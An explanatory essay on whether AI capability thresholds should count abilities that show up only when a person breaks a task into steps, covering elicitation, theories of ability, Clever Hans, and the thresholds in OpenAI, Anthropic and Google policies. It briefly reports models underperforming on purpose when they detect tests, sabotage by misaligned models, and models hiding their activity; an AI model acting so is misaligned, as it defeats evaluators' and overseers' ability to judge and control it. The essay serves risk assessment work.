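# Should dangerous-capability thresholds count abilities that appear only when a person breaks down the task?

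## What capability thresholds are and what they trigger

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. These abilities could contribute to harm on a very large scale. Company policies most often name help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers run capability evaluations, which measure what the model can do when testers try to get its best performance.

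METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such abilities, introduced the idea of policies built this way in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds, and the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act calls for its signatories to set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do.

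People ultimately care about harm, but thresholds are set on ability because it is easier to evaluate, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate harm directly. They write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as $N \times P \times h$, where $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the damage from a success. For cyberattacks, they could fill in the formula only with many estimates of their own, which they call illustrative. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to produce a number. A threshold on ability is in effect a guess about $P$, and sometimes about $N$, made without reliable figures for the other terms.

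### From a feared event to a safeguard

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind gets from a feared harm to a safeguard. Analysts first write down a realistic route by which someone could cause severe harm. From that they work out what a model would have to be able to do, and they set the threshold there. Nobody can test the harmful task itself, so they choose a safe proxy task that calls on the same ability and decide which score on it counts as reaching the threshold. A model that reaches that score gets the safeguards.

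A harmless case makes this easier to follow. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, gave an AI agent (a model that works towards a goal by using software tools) the job of building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's App Store. That meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and seeing the app through review. The agent managed it, and the app went on sale or at least on display in the store. The experiment had no threshold attached, but its designers did warn that agents may soon submit apps in bulk, as spam, and one can build the rest of the chain from there:

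- *Risk scenario:* one person floods the store with thousands of worthless apps.
- *Threshold:* a model can take an app from idea to publication with nobody helping.
- *Proxy task:* publish one simple app, once.
- *Result:* the agent published it, at a cost of about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review.
- *Safeguard:* a limit on submissions by agents, say, or stricter screening by the store. (What actually happened was milder: the team told Apple four weeks before it first made the findings public.)

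Even this result needs some interpreting, because at one point the agent forgot where certain credentials were and a person had to step in. Read strictly, a threshold that specifies "with nobody helping" was not crossed. But having to remind an agent where a password is would hardly deter a spammer. Kapoor and colleagues concede that it can be hard to separate what the agent accomplished from what the human contributed, and that a headline result can overstate an agent's autonomy unless the testers document every intervention.

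Evaluations for dangerous abilities usually combine results from many proxy tasks into one score. An example protocol that METR (2024) published for autonomous abilities sorts tasks into levels by how long a skilled person needs for them. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and the times quadruple with each level, up to 256 hours at level 6. The tester adds up the model's success rates across the levels to get a total $L$, and converts it into hours with $H = 4^{L}/60$. A model that passes every task at level 0, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the next four levels, and none beyond, has $L = 3.34$ and a score of about 1.7 hours. The developer then adjusts the score for improvements that further work might bring, and compares it with the threshold at which its policy requires a safeguard. METR was unwilling to defend a full set of thresholds, but said that a substantial risk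 of catastrophe seemed unlikely with a score below one hour, a figure it called very conservative.

Almost every policy in METR's later survey promises to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and all twelve promise limits on how people can use the model. Those limits include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users ask of it, and restricting some abilities to vetted users. Nine policies state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, calls these promises "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will take certain precautions. It also records that in 2025 several developers took the precautions because they could not rule out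 that their new models had crossed a threshold, although they had not shown that the models had done so.

### Why a failed test settles little

Developers have trouble ruling such things out because a model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Everything testers do to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for such risks, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They can also use a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty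 times more computing power in training would have.

A test result is therefore a lower bound on ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that a model that completes a task can do at least that much, while a failure shows only that these testers, with these tools, did not get it to succeed. Their main example is a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the flaws. After a different team built a new scaffold around the same model, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

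Testers can also bring out more of a model's ability by giving it a larger budget. Anterola and colleagues discuss a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, on which models improved by up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails to finish the attack in ten tries at the larger budget might finish it with an even larger one, so Anterola and colleagues include the budget in their proposed threshold. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that compares elicitation techniques, notes that people have sometimes brought out hidden abilities long after a model's release. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, concludes that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a test set-up unless it comes with an account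 of the elicitation. Only seven of the twelve company policies mention trying to bring out a model's full ability.

However, the lower bound applies to the proxy task, and it may understate or overstate what the agent can do in the real world. An agent may fail a test because of a login check unrelated to the ability being tested. It may also pass because its developer trained it on very similar tasks, and any task defined precisely enough to test can also be trained for. Testers can introduce errors too, when they correct failures. METR's *autonomy evals guide* describes a procedure in which testers correct failures during a run if further work on the model would easily have fixed them. According to the guide, the score will be too high if testers mistake a real failure for an easily fixed one. So even tests of autonomy can include human help, and someone has to decide which help is acceptable.

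### Harm through people and harm by the model itself

Shah and colleagues sort dangers by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Thresholds divide dangers slightly differently, by who directs the work. A misuse threshold concerns harm that people cause with a model's help, while an autonomy threshold concerns what a model can do with no person directing it. METR's 2024 protocol is about systems that can carry out substantial harmful tasks from end to end without people being the bottleneck. It covers the case of a thief who steals a model and sets it to work, where the thief has the bad intent but the model does the work unaided.

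Elicitation has a different purpose in each case. For misuse, it has to establish the most a human adversary could get out of the model. The testers stand in for the threat actor, the kind of person or group assumed in the risk scenario. Their failure to cause simulated harm is reassuring only if they are at least as skilled, patient and well equipped as that actor. AISI therefore uses elicitation experiments to compare what actors with different skills, knowledge and computing resources could get from a model. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but doubt that they can match a state. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, but they lose that advantage if someone steals that version.

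For harm by the model itself, elicitation has to establish the limits of what the model might do on its own once it is in use. Even testers who are more skilled than any likely criminal may still miss those limits, because the model might draw on abilities that no tester thought to look for. It might also perform badly on purpose when it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. Developers can try to train the poor performance away, but they need demonstrations of good performance to do so, and nobody can supply these for a skill beyond human reach. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can assess misuse in principle, given enough effort, but cannot robustly assess autonomous harm with present methods.

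A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, however well it tends to behave. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses one family of tests for what a model can do and another for what it tends to do.

### A task that a model passes only in pieces

Six friends come home from a week's holiday and ask a model to work out who owes whom. They give it a folder of receipts and their group messages. Suppose that the model adds everything up, divides by six, and overlooks that two of them left on the Wednesday. One of the friends then writes out the job as five steps and hands them over one at a time:

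1. List every payment, with its date and who made it.
2. Convert the foreign sums into pounds.
3. Note who was there for each expense.
4. Divide each expense among the people who were there.
5. Reduce the debts to the smallest number of transfers.

The model gets every step right, and the final answer is correct. The friend did none of the sums but noticed that it matters who was there, which the model had missed. The leading models of 2026 would probably manage the whole job without the friend's list, but the holiday stands in for tasks at the edge of what a model can do. The list is a human-supplied decomposition, which is a set of steps that a person, not the model, has worked out for that particular task. A model's unassisted performance is what it achieves with only the goal and its tools, and its assisted performance is what it achieves when a person also supplies steps, hints, choices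 or corrections.

In an evaluation for a dangerous ability, a model can fail the proxy task as a whole but pass it, or get further, once a tester has laid out the steps. Shevlane and colleagues touched on this issue in 2023 when they noted that the user, other people or other AI systems can sometimes supply an ability that a harmful plan requires. It remains a question whether success with that kind of help should count towards reaching the threshold.

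The answer affects both safety and how much developers spend. If developers count too many abilities, they adopt costly safeguards too early. Monitoring and restricted access then burden biologists and security researchers doing legitimate work, and Shah and colleagues warn that removing a dangerous ability from a model may prevent too many of its beneficial uses. METR suggested in 2024 that a developer whose model reaches a worrying score should often pause and build better tests before spending heavily on a risk that may not exist. METR also recognized that a developer under commercial pressure can design the new tests to produce the result it wants.

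If developers count too few abilities toward a threshold, safeguards arrive late, and the consequences depend on the kind of harm. With misuse, a developer that discovers the ability before release can still hold the model back, provided nobody has stolen it. Once the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot recall them. With autonomous harm, developers may need safeguards earlier, because a powerful and misaligned model could do damage during training or internal use, before the developer decides whether to release it.

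## Kinds of human help, and what it means for a model to have an ability

The friend's list for the holiday receipts helped the model in two ways. It put the work in a sensible order, and its third step, noting who was there for each expense, pointed the model to what it had missed. People call both kinds of help "breaking the task into steps". They also use the phrase for other kinds, some of which require much more from the helper and leave much less for the model to do.

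### What a helper can do

Suppose someone inherits a stained recipe card for their great-grandmother's cake, handwritten in German with old-fashioned measures, and asks a model to work out how to bake it. They could help the model in at least seven ways.

| Kind of help | Example | What the helper has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the work | "Translate the card first, then convert the measures." | Which parts depend on which |
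| Naming a subgoal | "Work out what size of tin she used." | That the size of the tin matters |
| Leaking part of the answer | "The smudged word is *Backpulver*, baking powder." | That part of the answer |
| Choosing among outputs | Asking for ten versions of the recipe and keeping the best | How to recognise a good recipe, though not how to write one |
| Correcting errors | "That is far too much salt." | What is wrong, and often roughly what would be right |
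| Joining the pieces | Putting the ingredients from one answer together with the timings from another | How the parts affect one another |
| Doing the physical work | Mixing and baking the cake | Manual skill, including things that no recipe mentions |

The kinds of help at the top of the table have no sharp boundaries between them. Almost anyone could suggest translating before converting. Asking about the tin takes someone who has baked and knows that a wider tin makes a thinner cake that is done sooner. A request to check whether the card leaves out the baking powder is phrased as a subgoal but gives away the answer. Some of the guiding questions in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, do the same.

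Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines assistance as a change in the input that lets an otherwise unchanged system reach a target with less work, or get further with the same work. The example is a hint that tells a model which function in a program is faulty but does not supply a fix. If finding the fault is the hard part, the hint removes most of the work. Sunehag also measures how much help a system needs to reach a level of performance $q$ on a task $\tau$ while doing at most $B$ work. This measure, $K^{\tau,q}(B)$, is the length of the shortest extra input that lets the system do so. It stays the same or falls as $B$ rises, because a system allowed to do more work may find for itself what a hint would have told it. Length is a poor measure of help when the answer is short, because a single word can give the whole answer to a yes-or-no question, while a page of instructions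 about the order of work may reveal none of it.

Even a person who only chooses among a model's outputs adds information, though the model wrote every word. Picking one version out of 64 provides as much information as answering six yes-or-no questions. If a model gets a recipe right in 2% of attempts, a hundred independent attempts include at least one correct version with probability $1-(1-0.02)^{100}$, or about 87%. Anyone who can recognize a correct version can therefore get one fairly reliably from a model that usually fails.

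In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine an extreme case, a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. UNIFORM would eventually produce a perfect recipe, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a person would have to give about 2,000 yes-or-no answers to find one particular 130-token recipe among its outputs, and would in effect be writing the recipe. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks on which a model almost never succeeds from tasks that it reliably solves, with an unstable region in between. A person choosing among outputs makes the most difference in that region, provided that the outputs are easy to check. Checking would be slow if, for example, the person had to bake a hundred cakes to judge a hundred recipes.

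Corrections give the model information in the same way, even when the helper explains nothing. If the smudged word could be any of ten ingredients, a helper who says "no" to nine of them has told the model which one it is.

The work of joining pieces is easy to overlook, because every piece may already be right. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave eight models a set of simulated blocks and a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. Most of the models could estimate the height of one block reasonably well by measuring it repeatedly. When the job was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which calls for the same measurements, they often took too few. Everitt and colleagues express the loss as

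$$\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{predicted}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on the whole task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_{\text{predicted}}$ is the score that a simulated model would get if it did every part as well as the real model does that part in isolation. A value of 1 means that the model lost nothing when it had to combine the parts. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. These models are from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far stronger, so the scores matter less than what one makes of them. Everitt and colleagues interpret a low value as a failure to use abilities that the model has. One could just as well say that the model lacks a further ability, that of doing a part properly while busy with the whole.

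Physical work can hide corrections. An experienced baker who sees a runny batter adds flour, and may never notice that the recipe was wrong.

### Who or what supplies the help

The advice to translate first could come from the person who wants the cake, from a pastry chef whose job is to test the model, or from software that prompts the model to plan before every job. The model could also translate first without being advised to. In a test for a dangerous ability, the threat actor is like the person who wants the cake, and an expert evaluator is like the pastry chef. The evaluator may supply steps that the threat actor could not.

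Unlike both people, the author of reusable software never saw the recipe card. A standing instruction to list everything one needs to know before starting might lead the model to think of the tin, but the instruction doesn't mention one. If someone types the chef's advice about this particular cake into a program, the advice is still a human-supplied decomposition, not reusable software. One can check by running the same program on an unrelated job and seeing whether it still helps.

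Whether the software's contribution counts as help depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system includes both the model and its software, a prompt the software writes is the system's own work, and only a hint from outside counts as input. If the system is the model alone, the software's prompt is input too. Sunehag accepts either boundary as long as it stays fixed throughout a comparison. Harding and Sharadin draw it around the function that turns a string of tokens into scores for the next token, but they add that anything evaluators keep the same in every test may as well count as part of the model. A scaffold could qualify by that standard, but a list of steps for one recipe could not.

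*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper about AI hacking tools, cites research in which a single frontier model's pass rates varied roughly fourfold depending on the software around it. It argues that any assessment behind a decision to restrict AI must state which component it credits for the result.

### What it takes to have an ability

Harding and Sharadin illustrate their account with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so Kevin has to be right reliably. A wrong verdict in a badly lit room doesn't show that he lacks the ability. Even a perfect record proves little if he has memorised the labels of these vases, or if he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be more damaged.

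Harding and Sharadin say that people who work on machine learning mostly assume a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. They object that this standard counts successes that have nothing to do with the ability. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add.

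They therefore propose that a model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They call this "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. To find out whether a model is trying to add, a tester changes the input in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the output, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model instructed to output 57, the correct sum, fails the first test. A model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may output 57 by chance, but will probably fail the second. Evaluators discard the outputs on which the model was not trying and count its successes among the rest. They repeat this under several sets of conditions, and the model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set.

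This account allows many kinds of help. Evaluators may use whatever prompt best suits a particular model. A few worked examples can get the model to try the right thing, and an instruction to reason step by step can make it more likely to succeed once it tries. But Harding and Sharadin rule out prompts that lead to success only because the model repeats what the user told it.

A list of steps falls somewhere between a good prompt and a leaked answer, and their test can help show which it is closer to. Suppose one of the six friends on holiday doesn't drink, and the group has agreed that only the drinkers will pay for wine. The list given to the model has it divide each expense among the people who were there, which would wrongly charge the non-drinker for wine. If the model departs from the list and leaves the non-drinker out of the wine bill, it is trying to settle the accounts fairly. If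 it sticks to the list, it is trying to follow instructions, and doing that well is also an ability, but a different one from settling accounts fairly.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter condition, requiring performance to hold up under small changes to the question and the prompt. It distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. A model that succeeds only when given one exact list of steps could meet Harding and Sharadin's standard, for which success under one set of conditions is enough, but not this one.

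Kevin's bad lighting illustrates an older distinction in cognitive science. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists used puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did understand something about falling. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

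Models face their own obstacles to showing an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different answers.

On this view, help reveals an ability when it removes an obstacle that has nothing to do with that ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives the example of a student who fails a sum in her head but gets it right with pen and paper. People can disagree, though, about which obstacles are unrelated to an ability. The paper describes a dispute over letter puzzles that test reasoning by analogy. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. One group of researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.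 Another replied that the scrambled puzzles also require counting letters, which the models did badly without a tool.

The same dispute arises over a list of steps. A baking plan is an aid like pen and paper when the test is whether a model can read old German handwriting, but working out that plan is a large part of being able to reconstruct a recipe. The distinction between competence and performance cannot settle whether the plan is fair help until someone specifies the ability being tested.

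The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky wanted to measure what children could do both alone and with help. In the 1930s he described two children who could each solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old alone. When an adult asked leading questions or gave them the first step of a solution, one could reach the level of a twelve-year-old and the other only that of a nine-year-old. Vygotsky called the gap between what a child can do alone and with guidance the zone of proximal development, and thought it predicted what the child would soon manage alone.

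That prediction doesn't carry over directly to AI, because a model whose weights stay the same does not develop. Sunehag counts something as learning only if the system keeps something from earlier work that makes later tasks easier without anyone supplying it again. By this standard, a model that loses the list of steps when a conversation ends has learned nothing from it, though its developer could store the list in a file or train the next model on the transcript.

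### A slave boy and a horse

Plato's *Meno* describes a lesson that fits Vygotsky's idea well. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks a slave boy, who has never studied geometry, for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy answers four feet. Socrates gets him to work out that this would give an area of sixteen square feet, when they need eight. The boy then tries three feet, which makes nine, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates puts three more squares next to the first to make one large square, and draws a diagonal across each of the four. The diagonals enclose a tilted square, which the boy finds to have an area of eight. The answer is the side of this tilted square, which is the diagonal of the original square.

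Socrates insists that he is only asking questions, and the boy's master Meno agrees that all the answers were the boy's own. After Socrates starts the final drawing, the boy merely agrees in more than half of his replies, and in one he says that he doesn't understand. In the rest he gives small counts or comparisons, the area of the tilted square, and the line that forms its side. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the premises of Plato's argument, one of which is that nobody told the boy what to say during the questioning. That may be true of the early questions, but Socrates drew the diagonal. The boy followed the sums that ruled out two of his own answers, which shows that he could check an answer but not that he could find one.

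Plato partly concedes the point. Socrates says that the boy's true notions have only been stirred up, "as in a dream", and that he would come to know if someone often asked him the same questions in different forms. This is close to Harding and Sharadin's test. One could ask the boy to double a square with five-foot sides, where "the diagonal" is still the right answer, and then to triple it, where that answer is wrong.

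Another check is to give false help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, scores each step of a task when the model gets no results from earlier steps, correct results, or false ones. Socrates could have drawn a useless line and asked the same leading questions about it. He came close to this early on, when he asked whether a square with the doubled side would contain eight feet, and the boy said yes. But the boy was agreeing with his own mistake, so we can't tell whether he would have agreed to anything Socrates suggested.

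Researchers have since given Plato's problem to ChatGPT. The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* reports that they expected it to recite Socrates' famous solution. It used algebra instead, and gave that up only after they told it they were disappointed not to get an "elegant and exact" answer. That remark contained no geometry and, in Harding and Sharadin's terms, changed what the model was trying to do. Ynetnews' *ChatGPT was asked to solve a math riddle from ancient Greece* reports that the chatbot went back to algebra when the researchers later asked it to double a triangle, and reached a correct geometric answer after further guidance. The researchers compared this to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. The comparison is good only if the guidance was more like expressing disappointment than like drawing a diagonal for the model.

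A helper can also give away an answer without knowing it. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans could answer strangers even when von Osten was away, which made a deliberate trick unlikely. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if the horse could not see the questioner. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up a little when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them do so.

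Hans is a hard case for Harding and Sharadin's test, at least in its simplest form. The number of taps changes when the questioner changes 23 to 24 and stays the same when the questioner rewords the sum, so Hans passes both parts. A tester who varied only the sums would have concluded that the horse could add. Hans failed when Pfungst varied what the questioner knew. Harding and Sharadin accept that a tester has to find the changes that separate the ability from other possible explanations for the success, and that behaviour may not settle the matter.

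Vygotsky's measure also misjudges Hans. He scored nothing alone and very well with help, so by this measure he had a very large zone of proximal development. The measure works for children only when the help does not contain the answer. Firestone's distinction leads to a more sensible conclusion, that Hans was competent at reading people and not at arithmetic. But nobody could apply the distinction until someone had discovered the cue.

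Harding and Sharadin also allow for abilities that exist only in a particular setting. Kevin can't detect forgeries in general, but he could earn a living doing so at an auction house where he has already seen every vase. By the same reasoning, Hans could do sums when the person asking already knew the answer.

Evaluators can borrow Pfungst's method and have someone who doesn't know the solution write the steps. The steps are then much less likely to reveal it.

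### Assessing the person and the model together

What an evaluator needs to find out depends on how the result will be used. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that the point of evaluating an AI system is to predict how it will perform outside the test. For a misuse threshold, the evaluator needs to predict whether a person will cause harm with a model's help. In the formula for expected harm, $P$ is therefore the chance that the person and the model succeed together, regardless of which of them thought of each step.

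Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model even if the model can't create malware by itself. They treat these as separate claims and leave the connection between them for later work. It is reasonable to assign an ability to the person and the model together. *Capabilities* (2024), a paper on defining the concept, allows a group of entities to have a capability, as an orchestra can play a symphony that none of its members could play alone. Similarly, if the heir and the model could reconstruct the cake only by working together, the result would be the same however the credit was divided.

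A person and a model together can also be reliable when the model alone is not. The model that got the recipe right in 2% of attempts would fail any ordinary test of reliability, but with a person choosing among a hundred attempts, the two would succeed most of the time. Harding and Sharadin say in a footnote that for some harmful abilities a single success may be cause for concern.

But the success of a person and a model together is not enough to show that the model is dangerous, because the person might have succeeded without it. Von Osten and his horse Hans answered arithmetic questions correctly together, but von Osten could do the arithmetic alone. Evaluators therefore have to compare the pair with the same person using whatever other tools are available. The difference is called uplift. Evaluators also have to specify how skilled the person is, because uplift can depend on skill. A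 model might help someone who has never baked a lot and a pastry chef not at all. It might also help only the chef, if a beginner can't tell which of its suggestions are good.

An autonomy threshold is about what happens when no such person is there, so the system to assess is the model with its software. A tester who mentions the tin has done part of the work that the model would have to do without a person's help.

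## What current thresholds say about human help

Together, the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show most of the ways developers include human help in a threshold or leave it out. OpenAI was still applying the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to new models in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has been at version 3.1 since April.

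OpenAI describes its thresholds as things an AI system might be able to "help someone do" or "do on its own". None of the three companies gives a general rule about steps a person supplies, so readers have to work out the answer for each threshold.

| Human help assumed | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or team works with the model | Known biological weapons; novel ones made by an expert; an assistant for every AI researcher | Known weapons; novel weapons | Weapons; cyberattacks |
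| Nobody directs the model once it has a goal | Automated production of a biological threat; the most serious cyberattacks; fully automated AI research | Sabotage by a misaligned model; replacement of all research staff | Undermining human control; replacement of a research team |
| Not specified | Less serious cyberattacks; much faster AI progress | Much faster AI progress | Manipulation; much faster AI progress |

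### Weapons

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) enough help to create a known threat. The help has to be "counterfactual", meaning the novice could not have got it from the tools available in 2021.

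The scenario includes a novice, so this threshold allows for anything a novice could contribute, including a sensible order of questions, but not for a list of steps written by a virologist, which the novice doesn't have.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is similar, and gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background. But it requires that such people could both make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, while OpenAI's requires only that they could create one. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold first.

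Google defines the people a model might help by their resources rather than their training. A model reaches Google's critical level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" in Google's reference scenarios. The framework does not describe these scenarios, though they largely determine how much the actors can do for themselves. Version 3.1 added a lower "tracked capability level" for the same actors, at which the harm would be significant but not severe. Google applies proportionate safeguards at this level.

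The three companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI measures it against the tools of 2021, Google against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, against a world with the best AI models of 2023. When the baseline is fixed in the past, a model's help counts even if a competitor's current model offers the same help.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closest to settling whether human-supplied steps count. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model reaches the threshold if this team could use it to complete a project that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the project "end-to-end", but the team, not the model, completes it. Recent PhDs know how to divide a project into parts, so a model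 that fails when given only the goal could still reach this threshold. The test has to exclude steps that only the missing specialist could have written.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology in either of two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the full production cycle of a threat "without human intervention". A model that makes no progress on its own might still reach Critical by helping an expert.

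### Cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks by removing the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't specify how much a person may direct those operations. OpenAI later restated the level in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, and added that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations.

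The Critical level is much more explicit. A model reaches it by meeting either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, at all levels of severity, "without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end, "given only a high level desired goal".

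The first condition mentions a "tool-augmented" model, so software that gives the model tools is acceptable where a human adviser is not.

Unlike OpenAI's Critical threshold, Google's critical level for cyberattacks only requires a model to make attackers sufficiently more effective at high-impact attacks. A model that can carry out every step of a serious attack but needs a skilled criminal to plan it could reach Google's level and perhaps OpenAI's High, but not OpenAI's Critical. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

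### AI research and loss of control

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how the researchers worked in 2024. Such an assistant takes instructions, so the researchers may divide up the work. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either a research agent better than any human scientist or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The time measure does not account for how much people contributed.

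Anthropic also uses one measure of replacement and one of speed, and meeting either is enough to reach its threshold. The first is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one year and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined yearly gain is a factor of $3 \times 3 = 9$, and doubled progress would be a factor of $9^2 = 81$ in a year.

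In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the speed measure is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits has been hard to define. A model could therefore do much of a company's research, with or without detailed human plans, and still not meet the speed measure.

Google has separate levels for accelerating AI development and automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up development substantially beyond historical rates. Google expects such a speed-up to come from models built into workflows, not from a model alone. The automation level requires the model to do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

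Thresholds about loss of control assume much less human help. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with disastrous long-term effects. It includes cases where someone has directed the system towards sabotage, "either deliberately or inadvertently". The threshold therefore allows for a person supplying the goal, but doesn't mention one breaking the task into steps.

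OpenAI treats "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, as a subject for research and not yet as a threshold. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three provisional tiers for loss of control, which grade models by how much prompting they need. A model that deceives only in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios" belongs in the lowest tier, so a heavily assisted success counts, but not for much. The highest tier is for models that can work autonomously for long periods and hide what they are doing.

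### OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first designated a model as Critical in 2026. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI tightened security around Astra, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

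By September 1, OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to concluding that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced this finding and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI released Astra two days later, at first restricting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The evidence came from both automated and expert-led tests, and some of the automated tests included a good deal of human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit known flaws in a web browser's code engine. Astra received a short description of each flaw and the patch that had fixed it. People had therefore already found the flaws, which is half of what the Critical level requires. OpenAI also suspected that the score was inflated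 because Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training, so it built a second version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

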